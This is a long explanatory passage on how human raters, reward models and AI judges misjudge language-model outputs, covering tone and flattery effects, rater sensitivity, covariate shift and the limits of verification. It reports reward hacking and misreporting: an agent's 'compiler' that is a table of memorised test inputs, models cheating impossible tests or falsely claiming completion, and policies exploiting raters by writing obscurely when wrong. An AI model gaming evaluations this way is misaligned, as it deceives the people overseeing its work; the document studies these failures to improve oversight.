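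Raters would be right to use tone if it matched the model's internal certainty. When Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by selecting explanations with matching tone, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without such matching, tone can be almost uninformative. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive an explanation sounded and the model's internal certainty.

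### Agreement, formatting and difficult language

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features with matched pairs. For each answer, a language model wrote a version with more of one feature, such as flattery, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites, rather than the first rewrite and the original, because rewriting can itself polish a text or introduce mistakes, and this way both texts were subject to those effects. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers took the majority judgment.

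When one version of an answer flattered the user by agreeing with their opinion, the human majority chose that version about half the time, so flattery had no clear effect on them. AI judges, which are language models prompted to pick the better answer, chose it about 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge may therefore introduce a bias that the raters didn't have. But the raters were judging replies to someone else's opinion, and people may react differently when a model agrees with their own. The questions also expressed tastes, for example about modern art, so the test couldn't detect whether raters approve an answer because it endorses their own false belief, which would be a false positive.

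The reward models mostly agreed with people about formatting, differing from the human majority in only about 15% of the matched pairs. In a sample of the human choices used to train the models, raters picked the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had it. A preference for lists can produce either kind of error, depending on whether the formatted answer is wrong or correct. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected no gold labels, so the size of each effect is unknown.

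For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, mostly because the models favored these features more than people did. But difficult language can hide specific flaws from people. Hosking and colleagues also asked models to write in complex language with technical terms. Crowd workers marked 3.2% of both the complex and the unmodified outputs as repetitive, while the researchers found repetition in 15.2% of the complex outputs and 5.1% of the unmodified ones. The researchers' percentages represent only about nine and three outputs, but the difference is consistent with complex language hiding repetition from crowd workers. Factual errors showed no such pattern, as crowd workers missed most of them in both simple and complex language. An output's structure can matter as well as its vocabulary, and Wen and colleagues later found that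 a trained policy wrote less readable programs.

### Votes in public arenas

Public arenas collect far more judgments than any experiment. A visitor enters a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They used a method called style control, which the arena LMArena had applied in 2024. It adds the differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

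$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\, \Delta_f\Big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between their answers in feature $f$, measured in standard deviations, and $\gamma_f$ is the weight of that feature in the votes.

With the other features held constant, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, or a win rate of about 53% against an otherwise equal answer. More varied vocabulary was associated with 17% higher odds, and greater length with 8%. These effects are small for a single vote, but they add up over many votes for models with a consistent style. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On the arena's live leaderboard, adjusting for only length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium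 from 2nd to 28th.

Adjusting the ranking for style may not make it more accurate. If voters' taste for style were simply an error, removing its effect should bring the ranking closer to tests of ability that involve no votes, but Zilinskas and colleagues found no such improvement. The rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. The difference between the first two is well within the margin of error. Better models may organize their answers better, in which case style control removes evidence of quality. Researchers can use these votes to identify features worth testing, but not to determine which verdicts were wrong.

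A medical study comes closer because its raters also assessed accuracy and harm. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 choices by more than 736 clinicians. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, received a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. Llama 3.3 70B failed in only 6.8% but came second to last in preference. The models didn't all face the same cases, so this comparison may be unfair. A more direct analysis compared the two answers in each pair. Differences in length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than differences in their own ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did. Elhassan and colleagues call the first three surface features, although completeness is surely part of a good medical answer.

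### Raters who expect the model to be right

Raters also misjudge outputs because of what they believe about the model. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 UK freelancers to judge 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first gave a probability for each option. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and updated their estimate. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes, they gave a final estimate. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

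GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants ended up right on 74% without the research questions and 73% with them, so they did no better by checking its answers than they would have by accepting them all. They moved less toward the model's answers when it was wrong, but their confidence in those wrong answers still rose when they saw them and rose again after the research. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the model, and one wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

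Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. The experiment can't fully separate this bias from reasonable inference, because no group did the research without first seeing the model's answer. Someone who knows that a model is usually right, and finds no evidence against its answer in 20 minutes, has some reason to trust that answer more. But reasonable trust can be just as harmful for training. A rater who accepted every answer here would have an error rate of only 25% but a false positive rate of 100%, and the policy would be rewarded equally for correct and incorrect answers.

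*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the paper, describes an earlier experiment in which 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about similar problems. On average, the odds that participants gave to the model's answer rose by a factor of 4.5 when the answer was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. The half who first read arguments for both options moved less toward the model's answer and did better on questions that the model got wrong, although their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Most participants in both experiments knew little about these subjects, and raters generally make more errors on harder tasks.

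### Measuring errors with matched pairs

None of these studies gives a developer the false positive and false negative rates for a particular group of raters and a particular policy. A developer can measure them in four steps.

1. **Choose candidate features.** The published effects are a starting point. Raters' written reasons can suggest more, as can cases where a rater and a gold label disagreed.
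2. **Build matched pairs.** Take correct and wrong outputs, and make two versions of each that differ in one feature. Rewriting twice, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, cancels some of the side effects. Someone then has to check that both versions are still correct or still wrong, because a rewrite that adds confidence can easily add a false claim.
3. **Collect verdicts.** Each rater should see only one version of an output, under the same time limit and instructions as in training. Different raters see the other version, and every rater gets a mix of versions.
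4. **Tabulate the errors.** Calculate the false positive rate from the wrong outputs and the false negative rate from the correct ones, separately for each version.

If raters normally choose between two outputs, each comparison should contain one correct and one wrong output. The feature being tested should appear in the wrong output in half of the comparisons and in the correct output in the other half. If both outputs were correct, raters could show a preference for the feature, but they couldn't pick a wrong answer because of it.

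Suppose a developer tests 200 wrong and 200 correct outputs, and 60% of the policy's outputs are normally correct. The results below are invented.

| Version | Wrong outputs approved | Correct outputs rejected | Overall approval at 60% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 (30%) | 40 (20%) | 60% |
| More assertive | 90 (45%) | 24 (12%) | 71% |
| Harder to follow | 100 (50%) | 60 (30%) | 62% |

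With 200 wrong outputs per version, the 15-point rise for assertive tone has a margin of error of about 9 points. Detecting smaller effects requires more outputs, and most of the added outputs should be wrong ones if false positives are the main concern.

An assertive tone raises approval of both correct and wrong answers, so the policy benefits from using it in every answer. Hard-to-follow writing raises approval of wrong answers by 20 points and lowers approval of correct ones by 10. Overall approval barely changes, so a developer who looked only at the last column might miss these effects. A policy would do best by writing clearly when it is right and obscurely when it is wrong, which would bring approval to 68%. This would require some internal sign of whether its answer is correct. The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested had one, since their internal probabilities ranked a correct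 answer above a wrong one 75–78% of the time.

### Features the policy can produce

A feature can distort training only if the policy can produce more of it. Raters may make more mistakes about surgery than about cooking, but the policy can't change which prompts it gets. Nor can it produce more of a rater's general trust in the model. That trust can weaken the reward for being correct, but it favours one answer to a prompt over another only if some answers exploit it better. Among features of the output itself, the factor $p(1-p)$ in the covariance formula is largest for those that appear in half of the base policy's outputs.

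Length and formatting are easy to produce, but whether a policy adds more of them can depend on the reward model. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a policy trained with an English-language reward model wrote answers substantially longer than those the reward model had seen in training, with many more headers, lists and bold phrases. When a user asked for a folk tune in a text-based musical notation, the policy added several unrequested sections. Training with a multilingual reward model instead made answers slightly shorter.

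Developers should therefore score the matched pairs with the reward model as well as show them to the raters. They can also run best-of-16 with the reward model's scores and count how often each feature appears among the winners. If 20% of all outputs have an assertive tone but 50% of the winners do, the policy can produce that feature and the reward model gives it higher scores, so developers should use the largest samples to measure its error rates.

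## How rater error grows with task difficulty

Presentation affects a rater's verdict most when the rater can't tell whether an output is correct. A rater who can work out a sum will reject a wrong answer even if its tone is confident, but when the question concerns an unfamiliar branch of law, tone may be most of what the rater has to go on. A rater's *capability ceiling* is the level of difficulty above which their verdicts no longer correlate with correctness.

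### Sensitivity and bias

A rater's error rate depends on both *sensitivity*, which is how well the rater's verdicts separate correct outputs from wrong ones, and *bias*, which is the rater's general tendency to approve. Signal detection theory measures the two separately.

The standard version assumes that each output leaves the rater with an impression of its quality, which we can treat as a number. Impressions vary randomly along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and correct outputs make a better impression on average, by an amount $d'$. The rater approves whenever the impression exceeds some threshold. If $H$ is the share of correct outputs that the rater approves and $F$ is the false positive rate, then

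$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

Here $z$ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that $z(50\%) = 0$ and $z(84\%) = 1$. Sensitivity is $d'$, and bias is $c$, which is negative for lenient raters. A rater who approves 84% of correct outputs and 16% of wrong ones has $d' = 2$ and $c = 0$. Another who approves 98% of correct outputs and 50% of wrong ones has the same sensitivity but $c = -1$. Stricter instructions could move the second rater's threshold to match the first's, but they wouldn't make either rater better at telling right from wrong.

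Suppose an assertive tone raises the rater's impression of an answer by 0.5, whether or not the answer is correct. The table uses invented numbers to show how often a rater with $c = 0$ on plain answers approves each kind of answer.

| Sensitivity $d'$ | Correct, plain | Wrong, plain | Correct, assertive | Wrong, assertive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 16% | 93% | 31% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 84% | 50% |
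| 0 | 50% | 50% | 69% | 69% |

At $d' = 2$, being correct raises approval of a plain answer by 68 points, while an assertive tone adds 9 to 15. At $d' = 0$, being correct adds nothing and tone adds 19, so only presentation affects the reward on that task. The policy may still answer the hard task correctly because of what it learned on easier ones, but ratings of the hard task don't reward correctness.

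The reward can favour the wrong output even below the ceiling. Once $d'$ falls below 0.5, the size of the tone effect, a wrong assertive answer earns more approval than a correct plain one. A policy would still do best by being both correct and assertive, but an assertive tone is usually much easier to learn than correctness.

### Limits of time, expertise and information

Raters can have low sensitivity because they lack time, expertise or information, and the remedy depends on which of these they lack. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, raters had three minutes for a passage that takes most people about 15 minutes to read. With more time, or just a text search, the same raters could have caught a fabricated quotation.

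Careful human rating takes a lot of time at the scale of training, however. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that labeling 1,019 recordings of AI agents operating computers took about 800 hours of human work, or about 47 minutes per recording. This includes the work of three independent annotators and a review of their disagreements. They estimate that a modest reinforcement learning run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would take about 40,000 hours at the same rate.

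More time doesn't help much when a rater lacks the expertise to use it. GPQA, a benchmark from 2024, contains 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarizes the human results. Highly skilled people from other fields spent over 30 minutes per question on average, with unrestricted web access, and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Experts in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed. Hiring specialists reduces errors, but even they disagreed with the answer key on about a quarter of the remaining questions, so gold labels also become less certain as tasks get harder. GPT-4 scored 39% on the hardest GPQA questions when the benchmark came out, and later models have improved substantially.

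Missing information is a stricter limit, because it applies to every evaluator. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) points to a classical statistical bound on how well anyone can tell two kinds of output apart. In terms of approval rates, it is

$$H - F \le \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)$$

where $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of what the evaluator sees for correct and wrong outputs. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. It was close to zero for the real and faked grasps of OpenAI's simulated robot, which is why only a better view could help.

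Poor criteria can have a similar effect. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators compared pairs of answers on the same 100 tasks using two sets of rubrics. They picked the better answer 92% of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61% of the time with rubrics generated by Google's model Gemini. Guessing would have given 50%. The generated rubrics may have misled the annotators as well as leaving out criteria.

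A developer who doesn't know whether raters are limited mainly by time, information or expertise can vary one at a time. Some raters get more time, others get the missing material, and specialists judge the same outputs under the original conditions. The change that raises $d'$ the most identifies the main limit.

### Human accuracy on harder tasks

More recent human data show sensitivity falling gradually as errors get smaller. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted wrong ratings among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the full set. The experts flagged 55% of planted ratings that were off by four points, 41% of those off by three and 29% of those off by two. They also flagged 10% of the correct ratings. Sensitivity ($d'$) therefore fell from about 1.4 for four-point errors to 0.7 for two-point errors, which is still well above chance, even though the experts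 missed most of the two-point errors.

*Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation* (2025) measured a steeper decline among annotators who answered questions about banks' public disclosures. Without AI help, their answers agreed with the reference answers 67% of the time on simple questions, 61% on moderately complex ones and 35% on the most complex. An interactive AI tool raised agreement to 90% on simple questions but only to 41% on the most complex. The unaided group gave 153 answers in total, so its percentages are imprecise.

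Like the GPQA participants, these annotators answered questions themselves rather than judging someone else's answers. People who can't find an answer may still notice a mistake in one they are shown, so these figures don't translate directly into false positive rates. The freelancers Recchia and colleagues studied did judge a model's answers, but they did no better than if they had accepted every one.

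### AI judges and strong policies

AI evaluators also get worse on harder tasks, though not always in the same way as people. Sun and colleagues tested 27 AI judges on their recordings. Each judge read the agent's written thoughts and actions, looked at the last five screenshots and decided whether the agent had completed its task. The researchers also selected a hard set of 284 recordings, mostly ones their human annotators had disagreed about. The table shows results for two of the judges, with $d'$ calculated from their approval rates.

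| Judge | Set | Successful runs approved | Failed runs approved | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All | 91.1% | 11.1% | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hard | 69.8% | 30.3% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | All | 99.1% | 45.1% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Hard | 97.7% | 97.5% | 0.0 |

Across all recordings, the two judges have similar sensitivity and differ mainly in leniency. On the hard set, Qwen3-VL-235B approves nearly every run. Accuracy alone is a poor guide on this set because 70% of the runs were failures. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge at 69.7%, but a judge that rejected every run would have scored about the same.

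The hard set overstates how much difficulty alone increases rater error, because it was built to include failed runs that look like successes. But a policy trained against a judge is likely to produce more of these runs.

Sun and colleagues also trained their own judge to be less lenient. Its accuracy on the hard set rose from 39% to 60%, mainly because it rejected more runs, which helps when most runs are failures. Training didn't improve its sensitivity, or ability to tell successful runs from failed ones. Its $d'$ was about 0.9 before training and 0.6 after, though the first figure is imprecise because the untrained judge rejected only about two successful runs.

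AI judges also make more errors on longer runs. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, eight AI judges agreed with the benchmark's own checking programs on 76% of shorter runs but only 57% of runs longer than 16 steps. Sun and colleagues report that the false positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37. These figures must be shares of all runs rather than of failed runs, because 88% of the judges' errors were false positives, and 88% of the 24% error rate on shorter runs is 21%.

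Part of this rise may occur because long runs include more failures. In the OSReward recordings, failed runs were much longer than successful ones. If that is also true on OSWorld, a lenient judge would make more errors on long runs even if it approved the same share of failures as on short ones. Sun and colleagues instead explain the rise by arguing that five screenshots can't confirm that a long task was completed. But when they gave judges between one and 16 screenshots from their own recordings, accuracy varied by only two or three points and showed no trend. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average. The judges seem to rely on the agent's own account, so extra screenshots may not help unless the judges also learn to check that account.

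In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without an answer key. On harder problems, the judges accepted a smaller share of the correct solutions, while the share of wrong solutions they accepted showed no clear trend. The judges tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the solution, so on hard problems they often rejected a correct solution because their own answer was wrong.

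How often judges wrongly accepted a solution depended on which model wrote it. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of wrong mathematical solutions from the weak model Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models' solutions contained contradictions or other surface errors, while strong models more often made one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

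None of these models had trained against the judges, so the stronger models' errors were harder to catch simply because those models were better at reasoning. A policy that gets better at reasoning during training could raise its evaluator's false positive rate without exploiting any particular weakness, though its outputs may still improve overall. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct solutions from both a weak model and a strong one. If the weak model is right half the time, filtering with the judge might cut its share of wrong answers from 50% to 25%, while a strong model that is right 90% of the time might see its share fall only from 10% to 9%.

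Zhou and colleagues found that judges' accuracy on hard mathematical problems levelled off at about 65%, however good the judges were at solving problems themselves. GPT-4o was little better than a model with 7 billion parameters at filtering the solutions of strong models. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to current judges.

### Test suites and large programs

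Unlike human raters, test suites aren't affected by fatigue or impressive-looking output, but they can check only what their tests cover. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small text parser to a complete operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then combined those features as a real user would, without adding any requirements. For a database, the visible tests covered joining, grouping and selecting data one at a time, and a hidden test used all three in one query.

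The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates grew with program size. At the 90th percentile, it rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. One agent submitted a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs.

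The large programs were about nine times longer than the small ones but had almost the same number of visible tests, an average of 54 compared with 53. The number of tests per thousand lines therefore fell from about 10 to about 1, so the loss of reliability is at least partly due to a lack of coverage, which more tests could reduce. An honest programmer could also fail the hidden tests because of ordinary bugs, although Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking.

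More capable models had smaller gaps. This need not contradict Zhou and colleagues, because a stronger model can write fewer faulty programs and still make each remaining fault harder to spot. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, concludes from experiments with four kinds of reward for coding agents that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy becomes more capable.

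### Tasks without clear criteria

Hidden tests provide gold labels for programs, but many tasks have nothing comparable. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) calls a task fuzzy if it lacks clear evaluation criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognize a picture of a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. Others are *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, where human judgment is also systematically flawed.

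A paper from the UK's AI Security Institute discusses using AI agents for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some of this work is hard to supervise, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small, safe model reveals about a more powerful one, or combining evidence from studies that share assumptions. Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 10%. A reviewer who checks each paper carefully might still misjudge the combined evidence.

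Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors of trained agents to concentrate where reviewers are least likely to catch them, because training on approval removes mainly the mistakes that reviewers notice. They add that AI systems may make mistakes that human reviewers aren't used to looking for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

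This argument concerns which errors remain, since training could reduce the total number of errors while making the rest harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI research could end up containing more errors than human research after review. They worry because a wrong safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake, whereas in most sciences later experiments correct such errors.

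The paper cites two results from developers' own reports as evidence that current models already misrepresent their work on difficult tasks. Both involve coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures measure different behaviours, so they don't show which model is more honest. Misconduct is easy to detect on an impossible task because every claim of success is false, but the incentive for it is also unusually strong because honest work can't pass the tests. The figures therefore show that the models have this tendency, but not how often it goes unnoticed in ordinary work.

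In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that AI systems "seem to barely try at all" on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. This is his impression from using the systems, not a measurement, and he suspects that it is partly due to causes other than a drive to appear successful.

### The argument that judging is easier than producing

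Many researchers expect human oversight to remain workable for some time because people can judge work they couldn't have produced. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Spectators can tell who is winning a game they play badly, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Employers assess staff in a fraction of the time the work takes. If alignment research is similar, people can let AI systems do most of it and focus on evaluating the results. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but only moments to check.

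Leike's most relevant evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours and reviewing it perhaps 12, yet two committees that reviewed the same papers agreed on 77% of decisions. This doesn't show that the decisions were accurate, because both committees could make the same mistake. Some of the agreement is also due to chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on 62.5% of decisions.

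AI models provide more direct evidence. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models write solutions to difficult mathematical problems and then check their own steps. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. But a model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so this shows only that the models' checking was better than automatic approval. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites a less favourable result, that models were worse at evaluating their answers than at producing them on three of four question-answering benchmarks.

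Leike named exceptions to the rule that judging work is easier than producing it. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and code that isn't safe to run may be easier to rewrite than to check for hidden flaws. He also warned that outputs designed to fool an evaluator may be much harder to judge than ordinary ones. A commenter in the forum discussion *A minimal viable product for alignment* considered this the central problem, because optimizing research to look promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. Chess spectators and shoppers have an easier job than that reviewer. A losing chess position, for example, has not been selected from thousands because it looks like a winning one.

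Judging an output is clearly easier than producing it when every wrong output breaks a rule that the evaluator can check fully and with little effort. Sudokus, formal proofs and quotations from a known text meet this condition. Wei's other example, a website like Instagram, meets it less fully, although the site takes years to build and anyone can quickly try it out. Like SpecBench's visible tests, a quick trial can miss faults that appear only when features interact. The advantage may disappear when spotting an error takes the same expertise as avoiding it, or when the consequences that would reveal the error come too late.

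In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, now at Anthropic, reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. He still expects researchers to be able to supervise an AI system that does alignment research at a human level, because the work is in their own field and they can understand it. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that experts can understand a theory and still be collectively wrong about it, as nineteenth-century physicists were about the aether, the medium that supposedly carried light. The disagreement depends on how reliably researchers would catch errors in work from an AI trained to win their approval, which neither side has measured.

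## Measuring the shift between reward-model data and policy outputs

Developers usually measure an evaluator's accuracy on outputs they collected before training, so they need to know how far the policy's outputs have shifted since then.

### What covariate shift assumes

In RLHF, covariate shift means that the mix of prompts and outputs changes but each output's chance of approval doesn't. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, describe the mix before and after training with two distributions:

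$$D_{\text{train}}(x,y) = \rho_{\text{label}}(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x), \qquad D_{\pi}(x,y) = \rho(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)$$

The reward model learned from prompts drawn from $\rho_{\text{label}}$ and outputs drawn from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The trained policy $\pi$ now answers prompts drawn from $\rho$. The density ratio is

$$w(x,y) = \frac{D_\pi(x,y)}{D_{\text{train}}(x,y)}$$

If the prompts haven't changed, $w$ is the output's new probability divided by its old one. If several models generated the outputs that raters compared, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the mixture of those models, which may differ from the base policy.

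This account fails when raters change how they judge, as when scores on a ten-point scale drifted during OpenAI's 2019 experiments. Raters may tire, receive new instructions or learn to recognize patterns in the policy's outputs. Their earlier ratings are then out of date, even for outputs that are no more common than before.

### A bound on the error after training

Let $e(x,y)$ be the evaluator's score for an output minus the correct score, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers want to know the average of $e$ on the policy's outputs, but at best they know the mean squared error (MSE) on the training distribution. Tang and colleagues connect the two:

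$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[e]\big| = \big|\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[w\,e]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[e^2]} \;=\; C\,\sqrt{\text{MSE}_{\text{train}}}$$

The first step rewrites an average over the policy's outputs as a weighted average over the training data. The second is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the sizes of its two factors. The factor $C$ is the *chi-squared coverage coefficient*. Since $w$ averages 1 over the training data,

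$$C = \sqrt{1 + \chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\big[(w-1)^2\big]$$

$C$ equals 1 when there is no shift and grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that were rare in the training data. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) calls $C^2$ the "coverage coefficient". $C^2$ is also the average density ratio over the policy's own outputs.

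The bound requires that every output the policy can produce had some chance of appearing in the training data, and that $\chi^2$ is finite. The reward model doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. But developers usually can't calculate the MSE from the data they have, because it compares the model's scores with the correct reward, which preference labels don't provide.

Tang and colleagues also show that $C$ is at most the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for the policy. If legal questions made up 5% of the prompts that raters saw but make up 20% now, the prompt factor is about 1.2 even when the policy hasn't changed. Labeling more legal questions would reduce this factor, while labeling newer outputs would reduce the policy factor.

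The same inequality also applies to human verdicts. In the plain-and-dense example, a wrong verdict has a squared error of 1 and a right one has 0, so the MSE equals the raters' error rate, 11.5%. The table compares the resulting bound with the actual error rate as dense answers become more common.

| | Base policy | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 20$ | $\beta = 30$ | Only dense answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
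| Density ratio, dense answers | 1 | 3.3 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 10 |
| Density ratio, plain answers | 1 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Coverage coefficient $C$ | 1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Bound on rater error rate | 34% | 43% | 75% | 98% | 107% |
| Actual rater error rate | 11.5% | 22% | 38% | 48% | 52% |

If the policy gives only dense answers, their density ratio is 10 because they used to make up a tenth of outputs. Then $C^2 = 0.1 \times 10^2 = 10$, and the bound is $\sqrt{10 \times 0.115}$, or 107%. Error rates can't exceed 100%, so the bound doesn't rule any out.

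The bound is weak because it uses only the size of the shift and the average error, so it must hold even if the policy moved to exactly the outputs that raters misjudge. If raters had misjudged every dense answer and no plain ones, their average error would have been 10%, but their error rate on the fully dense policy would have been 100%.

The bound is also loose when there is no shift, giving 34% instead of 11.5%. For yes-or-no errors with an average rate $\varepsilon$, applying Cauchy–Schwarz to deviations from the average gives a tighter bound, $\varepsilon + \sqrt{\chi^2\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$. This is 11.5% for the base policy and 36% at $\beta = 10$, but for larger shifts it is almost the same as the original bound.

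Real language models shift much further than this. An output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each token in a 200-token answer becomes 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times more likely. In general, $C^2$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so at a KL divergence of 10 nats, the bound can fall below 100% only if the MSE is below 0.005%. Using a different argument, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) similarly conclude in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the KL divergence a reward model can support grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons it was trained on.

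### Why unlimited data may not help

More comparisons reduce the training error, so it might seem that enough data would make up for any shift. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that it may not. With unlimited comparisons between base-policy outputs, a reward model reaches the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that best predict raters' choices on those outputs. Once the policy has moved, training needs the parameters $\theta^*$ that best predict raters on the *new* outputs. If $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ is the average Bradley–Terry loss on pairs from the current policy, then by definition

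$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta^*)$$

More data from the base policy brings the reward model closer to $\theta^\circ$, not to $\theta^*$. Statisticians call an estimate *inconsistent* if it doesn't approach the right value even with unlimited data. The reward model's inconsistency carries over to the policy, which learns from the wrong scores and may never reach the outputs raters would like best.

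Suppose raters prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only fit a straight line to length. Nearly all of the base policy's answers are under 300 words, so the best-fitting line slopes upward. The policy then learns to write 600-word answers, which the reward model scores highly but raters dislike. Another million comparisons from the base policy would only estimate the upward slope more precisely.

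A reward model that could fit a curve would not have this problem, provided that the base policy wrote at least some long answers. The inconsistency argument therefore applies only if no choice of parameters lets the reward model fit the raters' preferences everywhere. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short proof. For any single input, the true probabilities achieve the lowest expected log loss, because any other probabilities add a KL divergence, which can't be negative. So if one set of parameters gives the true probabilities for every input, it remains the best choice when the mix of inputs shifts.

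The idea comes from Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). With enough data, weighting each training example by its density ratio works best for a model that can't fit the truth, while equal weights work best for a model that can. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues point out in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (2008) that switching to a very flexible model has a drawback, which is high variance, meaning that the model's predictions depend heavily on which examples happen to be in the data.

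Ackermann and colleagues assume that real reward models can't fit human preferences exactly. This is plausible, since people may look up a fact before choosing, for example, but it's hard to say how much of a real reward model's error would remain with unlimited data. They illustrate the problem with a tiny reward model learning a bumpy reward function over a plane. The model ranked pairs of points well near the initial policy, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved. The true reward rose at first and then declined.

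Their correction retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, weighting each by the product of its two outputs' density ratios. It needs no new labels, but it can leave little usable data. If the policy in the plain-and-dense example gave only dense answers, only comparisons between two dense answers would have any weight. These make up 1% of random pairs, or 600 out of 60,000, and each would count 100 times.

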